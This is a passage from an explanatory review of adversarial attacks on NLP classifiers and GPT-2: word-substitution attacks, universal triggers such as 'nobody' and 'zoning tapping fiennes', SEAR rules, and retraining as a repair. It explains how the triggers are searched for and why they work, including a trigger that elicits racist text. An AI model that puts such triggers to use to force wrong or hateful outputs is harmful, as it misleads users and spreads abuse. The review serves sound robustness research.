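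The formula treats replacements as independent, though Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that each replacement affects the choice of the next. They argue that the estimate is still more likely to be too generous than too harsh, partly because people are less willing to accept several changes than one.

The workers' ratings also show that a high automatic similarity score does not guarantee similar meaning. An attack called BAE required the highest sentence similarity of the four, yet its replacements received the lowest ratings, averaging 1.85 out of 7 in context. BAE takes its candidates from a language model, which proposes words that fit the sentence but can differ in meaning from the original word. Another attack took synonyms from a dictionary-like database. Workers gave its word pairs an average of 3.83 on their own but only 2.70 in context, because the synonym often belonged to a different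 sense of the word.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of attacks are invalid, while Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time. Both results can hold because replacing a word can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a review complains of characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed this to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged". A strict reader could deny that "engineered" means "contrived", which would make the attack invalid by Hauser and colleagues' definition. But the review is still unfavourable, so a model that calls it positive is wrong.

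In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) also found that people classified original and altered texts about equally well. In one example, they changed the opening of a spam message from "your application has been accepted" to "your petition has been recognized", among other changes. The new wording is odd, but the message is still plainly spam. The filter classified the original as spam with complete confidence, but gave the altered version an 89% probability of being genuine.

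*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compares several attacks using automatic measures and human judgements, and reports that most of them fool the classifier but often fail to preserve the original label properly. Jin and colleagues' figures come from only 100 sentences per task, with two judges for each. They make it likely that most of TextFooler's successes on film reviews were real errors. There is more doubt about inference, where changing one noun can change the correct label. Neither result supports using the attack success rate as an error rate unless people have labelled the altered texts.

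### Does "nobody" change the hypothesis?

The trigger "nobody" lowered two models' accuracy on SNLI's entailment pairs almost to zero. Wallace and colleagues counted the original label as correct, but adding the trigger may have changed the correct label. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". With the trigger, the hypothesis becomes "nobody some men are playing a sport". This is ungrammatical, but its most natural reading is that nobody is playing, which would make "contradiction" the correct label.

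Triggers for fact-checking models can also change the correct answer. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein point out that putting "none" in front of a supported claim can produce a claim that the evidence refutes. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers from the ordinary search were negations. The ten best triggers for turning "supports" into "refutes" lowered the model's F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. When the search also had to keep the claim's meaning similar, the score fell only to 0.702. Much of the original attack's apparent success may therefore have come from changing the correct answer.

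The strongest single trigger for that attack was "only", which lowered F1 to 0.014. Adding "only" changes the right answer less clearly than adding a negation does. Evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination supports the claim that it is one, but neither supports nor refutes the claim that *only* Cyprus is one. The right label for the second claim would be "not enough info", so a model that answered "refutes" would still be wrong.

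Neutral pairs are a better test of "nobody" because the right label stays neutral even if the word negates the hypothesis. For example, if a photograph's caption doesn't establish whether two men are brothers, both "they are brothers" and "they are not brothers" are neutral. Yet the trigger lowered accuracy on neutral pairs from 84.6% to 0.5% for one model and from 79.7% to 8.5% for the other. These look like real errors, unless "nobody" is read as a separate claim that there are no people in the picture.

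Other triggers are harder to explain as changes of meaning. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "mars" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.1%, and a random search found "sisters", which lowered it to 0.6%. Neither word is a negation. "Joyously" had a similar effect, but the resulting predictions are less clearly errors. A caption that mentions men playing a sport may not indicate whether they are enjoying it, so "neutral" could be the correct label.

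The triggers for question answering pass the test more easily. The words around the planted date "january 2014" make no intelligible claim about the event in the question, and the passage still contains the correct date. A trigger succeeded only if the model answered with exactly the planted phrase, so a different but acceptable answer could not count as a success. For GPT-2 there is no right answer, so the test is whether the output is acceptable. An explicitly racist statement is unacceptable even when it follows a nonsensical trigger.

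### Triggers that supply real evidence

Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search because a film review can contain both praise and criticism, so adding such words could change whether the review is favourable overall. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" gives no opinion of a film, so a favourable review that begins with it is still favourable.

Arockiaraj and colleagues' triggers express an opinion. One example puts "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a review that calls a film "as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". A person might read the combined text as hostile, sarcastic or confused. The model's negative verdict is not clearly wrong, because the added words are strongly negative. The researchers kept the original label and did not ask people to judge the combined text, so the 4% accuracy they report on positive reviews does not establish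 a 96% error rate.

Their random search supports this objection, because it lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 11%, close to the 9% that the ordinary gradient search reached with "sucks lifeless lifeless". Finding that insults make a review look negative takes little knowledge of a model's weaknesses. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where it lowered accuracy to 9%, compared with 20% for random search, but those triggers were mostly praise, such as "captivating".

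The trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" did not change the model's verdict on some reviews that begin with a criticism and end favourably, such as one that calls a film frustrating "and still oddly likable". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the model gives more weight to what follows words like "but" and "still". If so, the model was handling mixed opinions sensibly, and a trigger that adds another opinion partly tests how it balances them.

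### Answers lost and answers gained

Even when every edit is fair, a flip rate gives only half of the result, because it leaves out the wrong answers that an edit corrects. If an edit to N inputs loses L correct answers and gains G, then

flip rate = L / (number originally correct)

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

A rule that flips correct answers may also correct wrong ones, so it does not necessarily lower accuracy. The visual question-answering model of Ribeiro and colleagues answered 44.4% of its validation questions wrongly before any edit. The most damaging rule published for it, What NOUN → Which NOUN, flipped 3.9% of the correct answers, or about 2.2% of all the questions. Accuracy would stay the same if the rule also corrected about one in twenty of the wrong answers, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many it corrected.

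The lost answers would still be real errors. If two questions mean the same thing, a model that answers only one correctly is inconsistent, whichever wording it gets right. The flip rate therefore understates the model's inconsistency and overstates how much worse it performs with the new wording. A developer needs both L and G to tell these problems apart.

Studies of triggers often measure accuracy only on the class they attack, which leaves out any gains on other classes. A trigger that made a model answer "contradiction" every time would reduce its accuracy on entailment pairs to zero and raise it on contradictions to 100%. Arockiaraj and colleagues' results show a partial version of this effect. "Spaghetti" sharply lowered accuracy on entailment pairs but raised it on contradictions from 80% to 90%. "Because" lowered accuracy on contradictions by ten points and raised it on neutral pairs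 by eight, so reporting either class alone would misrepresent the word's effect.

### What a nonsensical trigger can still reveal

Wallace and colleagues argue that a trigger is useful for analysis because it works regardless of the text around it. When a single word pushes thousands of different sentence pairs towards the same label, the model must have some general tendency to connect that word, or the kind of text it creates, with that label. The trigger can reveal this tendency even if no sensible person would write it and the resulting input is meaningless, with no right answer for the model to miss.

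This reply does not require the original label to be correct. Suppose "nobody" really does turn every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. The model could be processing the negation correctly, or it could be predicting "contradiction" whenever the word appears. These explanations predict different results on ordinary sentences. For example, a premise describing an empty beach entails "Nobody is on the beach", but a model that only associates the word with the label will predict "contradiction". A trigger can therefore help identify natural inputs on which an error would be indisputable, even if it is poor evidence of an error on the inputs used to find it.

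## Do the rules show what a model has learned?

The success of the trigger "nobody" suggests that models have learned to connect the word with contradiction, but doesn't prove it. Researchers often call failure rules interpretable, and the word can mean at least three things:

- **Readable.** A person can understand what the rule does. The rule color → colour is readable, but the trigger "u^{b" is not.
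- **Causal.** The rule identifies why the model fails, such as a gap in its training data.
- **Predictive.** The rule allows someone to foresee failures on inputs that nobody has tried.

A rule can have one of these properties without the others. "Zoning tapping fiennes" means nothing to a reader, yet it predicts that a sentiment classifier will misjudge most favourable reviews when the phrase is added to them. The rule color → colour is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why the model fails. If the cause is a shortage of British spelling in the training data, words such as "grey" should also cause errors, but a reader couldn't tell that from the rule.

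Madsen and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that are useful to people from explanations that accurately reflect the model. They warn that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may be less faithful, and they class rules such as SEARs among the most abstract.

A trigger can also be readable because of the search rather than the model. Arockiaraj et al. and Wallace et al. attacked classifiers trained on the same film reviews, but they limited their searches differently, so the first found "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and the second found "zoning tapping fiennes". A developer who saw only one of these triggers would get a misleading idea of what such classifiers respond to.

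### Causes proposed for the replacement rules

The replacement rule with the best-supported cause is What NOUN → Which NOUN, as applied to the model that answers questions about pictures. All of that model's training questions began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". The dataset also has "which" questions, but they belong to a separate task where the answer is a region of the picture instead of text. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of "which" questions in the model's training.

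The same rule also flips some answers of BiDAF, the reading-comprehension model. BiDAF learned from SQuAD, whose question writers used their own words, so there is no obvious reason for "which" to be missing from its questions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest no cause for these failures. The failures that one rule triggers may therefore have different causes in different models.

For color → colour, they say only that the failures "probably" come from an American bias in data collection. This is plausible, but they don't report how often each spelling appears in the training questions. Someone with the data could count them, then check whether other British spellings cause similar failures.

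The paper proposes no cause for the sentiment rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film". The classifier works from single words and pairs of words, so the simplest explanation is that "film" appeared slightly more often in favourable training reviews and "movie" in unfavourable ones. Counting both words in the training reviews would also test this.

Retraining comes closer to a causal test. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models, most of the failures disappeared. This would be expected if the failures came from wordings missing from the training data, but a model that repeatedly sees two wordings with the same answer will probably learn to treat them alike, whatever the original problem was. The researchers also applied all the accepted rules for a task at once, so the result does not confirm the cause of any particular rule's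 failures.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

For natural language inference, researchers did count the words. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the share of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. If the word and the label are unrelated, this share equals p(word) times p(label), the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means that they occur together more often than chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) gives a form that is easier to use:

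PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

The term p(label | word) is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have the label. If 99 of the 100 hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the PMI is ln(0.99 / 0.333), or about 1.09. The maximum PMI for a label that covers a third of the data is ln 3, or about 1.10.

A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, also reaches the maximum PMI, although three cases are weak evidence. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count for each label. The word with 99 contradictions now has 199 out of an adjusted total of 400, and its PMI falls to 0.40. The word with three contradictions has 103 out of 303, and its PMI falls to 0.02. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 99% of them in contradictions, still has a PMI of 1.07. The adjustment favours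 words that are frequent and strongly linked to a label.

### Giveaway words in SNLI

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) used PMI to look for dataset artefacts in SNLI. It reports that artefacts alone allow about two thirds of the examples to be classified correctly, compared with about a third by guessing. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of a contradiction. Other words seem to come from shortcuts the crowdworkers used to write false sentences quickly. "Sleeping" contradicts any activity in a caption, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is probably common in contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs.

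*IndoNLI* (2021) supports the idea that such links come from the writers' habits. It introduces an Indonesian inference dataset with hypotheses written by both lay people and experts. PMI values were generally higher in the lay writers' data, where the three words most strongly linked to contradiction were all negations, compared with one of the top three in the experts' data. The experts also followed a procedure designed to reduce artefacts, so the difference may be due to their instructions as much as their expertise.

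Wallace and colleagues compared their triggers with these artefacts by ranking every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. All ten triggers they list for pushing predictions towards contradiction, including "cats", "aliens" and "sleeping", ranked in the top 3% of words. Of the ten for neutral, eight ranked in the top 2%, but "adoptive" was only at the 27th percentile. The match was weakest for entailment, where half of the ten triggers were in the top 5%.

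The search uses the model's gradients, not word counts, so this agreement is good evidence that the model had learned the artefacts. Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and put words with high PMI for contradiction in front of entailed hypotheses. One model's accuracy on those pairs fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". A person could therefore have predicted these failures from the training data alone. The result for "tv" is especially informative because, unlike "no" or "nobody", "tv" cannot make a true sentence false by negating it.

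Almost any stray word might have the same effect, since "spaghetti" and "mars" also caused large drops. Verma and Agarwal (2024) provide a comparison in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, where they tested the ELECTRA model on SNLI with two sets of words in front of the hypotheses. One set came from a gradient search on an older model, and the other was random words from the dataset.

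| Correct label | Accuracy without added words | With random words | With searched triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Random words caused some entailment errors, perhaps because any unsupported addition makes a hypothesis look less certain, but they had little other effect. The searched triggers were much more strongly associated with a label: 96% of the hypotheses containing "nobody" were contradictions, compared with 38% for the random word "hands". A third of all hypotheses were contradictions, so these shares correspond to PMIs of about 1.06 and 0.13 without the adjustment for rare words.

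Verma and Agarwal also trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 examples, half of which had triggers spread evenly across the three labels so that the triggers no longer predicted any label. Accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers then rose from 25.8% to 90.1%. This fits the explanation that the model had relied on the link between word and label, although the extra training may also have taught it to ignore an odd word at the start of a hypothesis.

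Models trained on SNLI still pick up on the same words. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a model given only the hypothesis, whose top features for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from single words and negations, which hypotheses would make that model highly confident. The classifier was right more than 78% of the time on hypotheses it had not seen. But a model without the premise has to rely on such clues, so the result does not show how much a model given both sentences depends on them.

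### Why contradictions are harder to change

Triggers hardly ever pushed predictions towards entailment, so PMI doesn't explain everything. If it did, a word linked to entailment should turn contradictions into entailments as easily as "nobody" does the opposite. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because models associate entailment with word overlap, meaning that the premise and hypothesis share many words. For example, "Some men are playing" shares more words with a caption about men playing football than "A dog is asleep" does.

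A trigger cannot exploit this association, because the same word goes in front of every hypothesis, while the words that would increase the overlap differ for every premise. "Nobody" appears in almost no captions, so adding it usually lowers the overlap slightly.

So the only wrong answer that a trigger can easily produce for a contradiction is neutral. Wallace and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When "joyously" was placed in front of contradictory hypotheses, one model's neutral answers rose from 10.1% to 29.0%, while its entailment answers fell from 5.1% to almost zero.

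However, word overlap cannot be the whole explanation. "Championship" made the same model label 98.4% of entailment pairs as neutral, so the model is very easy to push towards neutral. Something else must keep most contradictions from changing to neutral.

Verma and Agarwal suggest that contradictory hypotheses already contain more giveaway words, which compete with the trigger. They report that the five words most closely tied to each label together occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. If "sleeping" is already in the hypothesis, adding "joyously" may not change the answer. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* notes that even the most telling words are not very frequent, so many contradictions may contain none of them. Verma and Agarwal do not report how often triggers succeed on contradictions with and without giveaway words,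 a comparison that would test their explanation directly.

Neither form of protection is absolute, since Song and colleagues' five-word trigger changed the answers on most contradictions.

### What the question-answering triggers exploit

The triggers for SQuAD look readable at first. The one for "why" questions is "why how ; known because : to kill american people .", and "because" often comes before a reason. Wallace and colleagues checked whether such associations were enough to explain the attack. They took the four tokens before and after each correct answer in the dataset and calculated each token's PMI with the question type.

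"Because" had the highest PMI of any token before the answer to a "why" question. But "how", which the search had put in the "who" trigger, never appeared within four tokens before the answer to a "who" question. "Evergreen", in the "when" trigger, never appeared near the answer to a "when" question either.

The researchers then built triggers from high-PMI tokens without a gradient search. For each question type, they generated twenty random combinations of the top ten tokens and reported the one that worked best on average across five models. The table shows how often each method made BiDAF return the planted answer. It also shows the results of shuffling the words around the planted answer ten times, and of moving the whole trigger to the end of the passage.

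| Question type | Planted answer alone | High-PMI words | Searched trigger | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | Moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

High-PMI words were much less effective than in SNLI. They helped noticeably only with "who" questions and barely improved on the planted answer alone for "when" and "where" questions. They failed completely for "why" questions, even though "because" was among them.

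Tests with shortened questions give a better clue to what a model has learned. Earlier research had found that models often give the same answer when a question is cut to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" becomes "when?". When Wallace and colleagues shortened every question this way and added the triggers, BiDAF returned the planted answer to every "who?", "when?" and "where?" question, and to 96% of the "why?" questions.

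They conclude that the model relies heavily on type matching, or choosing a phrase that looks like the right kind of answer, such as a name for "who" or a date for "when". The other words in a full question can steer the model back to the correct answer, which would explain why the triggers succeed less often on full questions.

Choosing the planted name is not clearly an error, because "Who?" has no single correct answer if the passage mentions several people. But the model always chose it over every other name in the passage, which is striking. Wallace and colleagues do not report how often BiDAF would choose the planted name without the trigger words, so it is unclear how much those words contributed to the 100%.

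Type matching alone also cannot explain the results for full questions. Moving the "when" trigger to the end of the passage made it much less successful, even though it still contained a date. The words around the planted answer matter too. For "who" and "where", the average shuffled trigger kept most of its effect, so having suitable words nearby seems to matter more than their exact order. For "why", even the best of ten shuffles had a success rate of only 6.5%. A name is recognisable on its own, but "to kill american people" may look like a reason only when certain words come before it in a certain order.

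Wallace and colleagues also removed the trigger tokens one at a time. Each removal made the attack on BiDAF less successful, so even the tokens with no obvious connection to the question contributed. The analysis identifies a general tendency of the model but doesn't explain what every word in the trigger does.

### Unreadable triggers for GPT-2

The racist trigger for GPT-2 is harder to explain because there is no label for its words to correlate with. Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, examined whether similar triggers could control the topic and stance of GPT-2's text. The four subjects were vaccination, climate change, the shape of the Earth and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For each subject, they wrote target sentences supporting a claim, opposing it or mixing the two. They searched for 50 triggers per set of targets and generated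 20 texts with each trigger, for a total of 12,000 texts.

The table shows the share of texts that were on the intended subject. The ranges cover the three kinds of target.

| Subject | Average of 50 triggers | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 83–88% | 100% |
| Climate change | 73–86% | 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17–50% | 50–95% |
| Shape of the Earth | 6–19% | 55–75% |

The best trigger was judged on only 20 texts and came top of 50 partly by luck, so the averages are more reliable. They suggest that a subject is easier to trigger if GPT-2's training data contains a lot about it, although Heidenreich and Williams did not measure how common each subject was in that data.

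Controlling the position the text took was harder. Climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change, and vaccination triggers tended to produce text against vaccines, even when the target sentences took the opposite view. The target sentences had more influence on the position for the two fringe subjects, but those triggers often produced text about something else. The output thus depended partly on tendencies GPT-2 already had, so such triggers might be used to study those tendencies.

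The triggers themselves were much less informative. Frequent pieces of the flat-Earth triggers included "Illuminati", "Hitler" and "WTC", probably because people who discuss one conspiracy theory often mention others. That does not explain "fff" or the many stray symbols. The readable words in a trigger also did not reliably show whether it would work. "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally==" led to text about the shape of the Earth, but "Earth theoristsrenheit relativitycean logic" led to text about gravity and Einstein. Heidenreich and Williams leave open why universal triggers exist.

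In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) suggest that a trigger's embedding lies close to the embeddings of its target text. If so, the model would process the trigger much as it processes a meaningful sentence on the target subject, even though the trigger looks like gibberish to a person.

To test this, they compared the racist trigger with nine groups of sentences, including the original targets, other racist text, positive statements about racial and religious groups, and sentences about climate change. They averaged the embeddings from GPT-2's last layer over each sentence's tokens, which gave a list of 768 numbers per sentence. They then shortened these lists to various lengths between 3 and 250 numbers using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. On average, the trigger was closest to the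 target sentences and the other racist text. It was further from positive statements about the same groups, so shared subject matter cannot fully explain the closeness.

The evidence that a trigger works because of where its embedding lies is weaker. GPT-2 uses its last layer to predict the next token, so texts that lead to similar continuations are likely to have similar embeddings there. Closeness in that layer may therefore be a result of the trigger's effect. A stronger test would construct new phrases with embeddings in the same region, without selecting them for their effect, and check whether they also produce racist text. Subhash and colleagues acknowledge that shortening the lists may give an incomplete picture.

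Two more triggers, on vaccination and the shape of the Earth, were also close to their targets, but also to sentences arguing the opposite. The text they produced sometimes took the opposite side. The embeddings may therefore capture a trigger's subject better than its stance, which would fit Heidenreich and Williams's difficulty in controlling the stance.

The last of the racist trigger's four words names a racial group. When Subhash and colleagues replaced it with the names of other groups or nationalities, the model produced offensive text about those people instead. When they used 100 random English words in its place, only five led to problematic text. They also tried all 24 orders of the four words. Six produced coherent racist text, and in five of those the group's name came last. The last word seems to supply the subject, while the earlier words make a hostile continuation more likely.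 These results cover only one trigger, and the researchers judged the outputs by hand.

### Later tests of unreadable prompts

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested many more unreadable prompts on six language models. They used a method derived from the gradient search to find ten-token prompts that made a model produce exactly the same continuation as it had after an ordinary sentence. These prompts are not universal triggers, because each had its own target, but the search methods are closely related.

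They analysed 208 prompts for the main model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same, and could shorten 73% of the prompts. Some of the apparent code was therefore only filler, probably left over because the search had to use exactly ten tokens. They could almost never delete the last token, which usually had a natural connection to the next word. Most neighbouring tokens within the prompts, however, never occurred together in the model's training data.

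The researchers then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Others had only a few, usually with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada", so the model was evidently using the word's meaning despite the nonsense around it.

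The order of the tokens in the prompts also mattered, not just which tokens they contained. Shuffling the tokens almost always stopped the model from producing the original continuation, even when the last token stayed in place.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also labelled the tokens that looked important to them. The median number of harmless substitutes was 2 for those tokens and 15 for the rest, so people can partly interpret these prompts. But the four researchers who did the labelling had already seen the continuations, and explaining a prompt's known effect is easier than predicting what an unfamiliar prompt will do.

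Ordinary sentences gave similar results. On average, the researchers could remove 61% of the tokens from the original prompts without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. This suggests that unreadable prompts work through the model's normal processing of language rather than a separate fault.

These experiments change the input, but a more direct causal test changes the model's internal calculations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses one such test, activation patching, on triggers that make a model switch to another language. The researchers copied internal values from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how far the output moved towards the trigger's language. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers, and many of the components involved also handled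 ordinary text in that language. These triggers were planted during training, so the result doesn't explain the ones that gradient searches discover. The same method could test Subhash and colleagues' hypothesis, by copying values from a run with the racist trigger into a run with a harmless prompt and finding the layer at which the output becomes hostile.

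## Do the rules help people find and repair errors?

A developer can use a failure rule without knowing why it works, for instance by applying it to the training data and retraining the model. The search is worth running only if it finds errors that people would miss and the repair lasts when the wording changes again. In their work on SEARs, Ribeiro and colleagues ran two studies of people looking for errors and then a retraining experiment. All three used the film-review classifier and the model that answers questions about pictures.

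### Crowdworkers and the automatic search

The first study tested single paraphrases rather than rules. The researchers took 100 inputs per task that the model had answered correctly and gave each one to three crowdworkers. Each worker had ten attempts to reword the input so that the model's answer changed but the meaning did not, and saw the model's answer after every attempt. The worker then chose the successful attempt closest in meaning to the original. For the same inputs, the program submitted its highest-scoring paraphrase. In a third condition, workers picked whichever of the program's five best candidates was closest in meaning to the original.

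At least ten other workers rated each result's similarity to the original from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded if it changed the answer and the median rating was 4 or more.

| Source of the paraphrase | Success on visual questions | Success on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34% | 25% |
| Program | 36% | 26% |
| Program, with a worker choosing from its top five | 45% | 33% |

The program did about as well as the workers. Its lead of one or two points is far too small to matter with 100 inputs per task. Combining the program with the workers worked better, and picking one sentence out of five is presumably less effort than writing ten.

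People and the program often fooled the model on different inputs. For visual questions, both succeeded in 18% of the comparisons, only the program in another 18%, and only the worker in 16%, for a combined 52%. Adding a second worker instead of the program would also have increased the success rate, because two workers would not have fooled the model on exactly the same questions, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report by how much.

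The examples suggest that the program and the workers also succeeded with different kinds of edits. The program found failures caused by tiny changes, such as replacing "Where are the men?" with "Where are the males?" or "What kind of meat" with "What sort of meat". Workers who saw those questions found no successful paraphrase. But workers could see the picture, which the program could not, so one worker expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?". Workers also rebuilt whole sentences, for example by changing "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point".

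### Experts writing rules

The second study tested whether experts could find rules that cause many errors. Before judging the SEARs, the 26 experts wrote their own rules in an interface that showed validation examples and let them try out edits. When they entered a search-and-replace rule, the interface listed the inputs it matched and counted the errors it caused. The experts were asked to cause as many errors as possible without changing the meaning, and to submit up to ten of their best rules.

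Of the SEARs that each expert then accepted, only the first ten counted, to keep the comparison fair.

| | Visual questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flip rate of the accepted SEARs | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flip rate of both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

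The accepted SEARs flipped almost five times as many correct answers as the experts' rules on visual questions, and more than three times as many on film reviews. Adding the experts' rules to the SEARs raised the total by only about 1.5 points, so the SEARs already caused roughly half of the errors that the experts had found. Only half of the experts tried part-of-speech tags in their rules for visual questions, and only 36% did for reviews. Rules without tags usually match fewer inputs.

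These are large differences, but the experts had only about 15 minutes per task, and someone responsible for a product would spend longer. The reported times also exclude the program's running time. Everyone reviewed the SEARs after writing rules, when they already knew the task and the interface, which probably made the reviewing faster. Each expert alone judged whether their own rules preserved the meaning, whereas the first study used independent raters.

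The experts also started from scratch. In a later study of CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues gave some participants more help. Eighteen people with at least intermediate experience of NLP had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Only one had worked with the dataset before, yet participants given parts of CheckList found significant bugs. Those who received a list of skills to test, but no templates for generating sentences, often chose the right skill but wrote too few different cases to expose the fault. People who know what to test may therefore still need a program to generate varied cases.

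Later tools divide the work in this way. In AdaTest, a language model proposes tests and a person steers it. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs. But *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes models that people had debugged with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find. Another tool, CoDev, then quickly found about five more groups of errors for each concept it examined, so failing to find new errors is weak evidence that none are left.

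### Retraining on the failures

To repair their two models, Ribeiro and colleagues used the four visual rules and 16 sentiment rules that most of the experts had accepted. They applied them to the training data, added the rewritten copies to the originals and retrained. They then applied the rules to validation inputs that each model had answered correctly and counted the errors.

Iyyer and colleagues did much the same with paraphrases from SCPN and, for comparison, back-translation. For the SEARs, "failures" in the table means the error rate on inputs edited by the rules. For the paraphrases, it means the share of examples that at least one of up to ten paraphrases broke.

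| Repair | Failures before | Failures after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs, visual questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 55.6% | 54.3% |
| SEARs, film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| SCPN, SST | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Back-translation, SST | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Back-translation, SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

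Retraining on SEARs removed most of the failures. Ordinary accuracy changed slightly, by no more than it does after retraining with a different random starting point.

The repair with SCPN was much less complete. Its paraphrases vary far more than a few replacement rules do, so the model has more to learn. Some of the remaining failures are probably not errors, because SCPN's paraphrases sometimes change the correct label, and a model that classified those paraphrases correctly would still be counted as failing. Paraphrases with the same fault presumably entered the training data under the wrong label, which would have made the repair harder. Back-translation hardly helped on SST, which Iyyer and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety in sentence structure.

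Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to repair a sentiment classifier that triggers could cause to label negative reviews as positive. Their program alternated between attack and repair for 100 rounds. In each round, it searched for triggers that worked against the current model, added them to the start of training reviews, and trained the model on the result for up to five passes. The paper's summary reports that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but the direct comparison gives 3% for the unrepaired model and 49% for the best repaired one. Accuracy without triggers rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%.

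More than half of the attacked reviews therefore still received the wrong label. The figures also cover only negative reviews, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on positive reviews after the repair. A model that had just become more likely to label any review negative would have improved on both measures. The best result came from training only on reviews with triggers. When the training data also included the unaltered reviews, accuracy under attack reached only 33%.

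### The same rules in training and testing

The tests of all these repairs are weak because they used the same edits as the training, or edits from the same source. A visual model trained on thousands of questions with "colour" should cope with "colour" but may still fail on "grey". The fall from 12.6% to 1.4% shows that retraining worked for the four rules, but not whether it worked for any other wording. Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge that their result establishes robustness only to the templates they used. Arockiaraj and colleagues' test is somewhat stricter because their program searched for new triggers in every round, but it always searched in the same way.

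Jia and Liang's experiment suggests that little of the benefit of retraining may carry over to modified attacks. Their retrained reading model did well on the original distracting sentences, but on the modified ones its F1 score was only 4.9 points higher than that of the model without retraining. Its score on ordinary questions had barely changed, so a developer who tested only those questions and the original attack would have thought the repair had worked.

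### Missing data or a limit of the model?

How well a repair works can also indicate what was wrong. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving a trained model a small number of examples from a test that it fails, continuing the training, and then measuring its performance on both the difficult test and the original one. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both tests. The original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
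- Neither score changes. The model probably cannot learn to handle the problem.
- The score on the original test falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because they have different labels in different proportions, or different artefacts.

Two of the tests resemble universal triggers because they add the same phrase, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true", to every hypothesis in a natural language inference dataset. Neither phrase changes whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. An inference network called ESIM recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost on these tests after training on just 100 more examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set size. Its ordinary accuracy stayed high, so the problem was mostly in the original training data.

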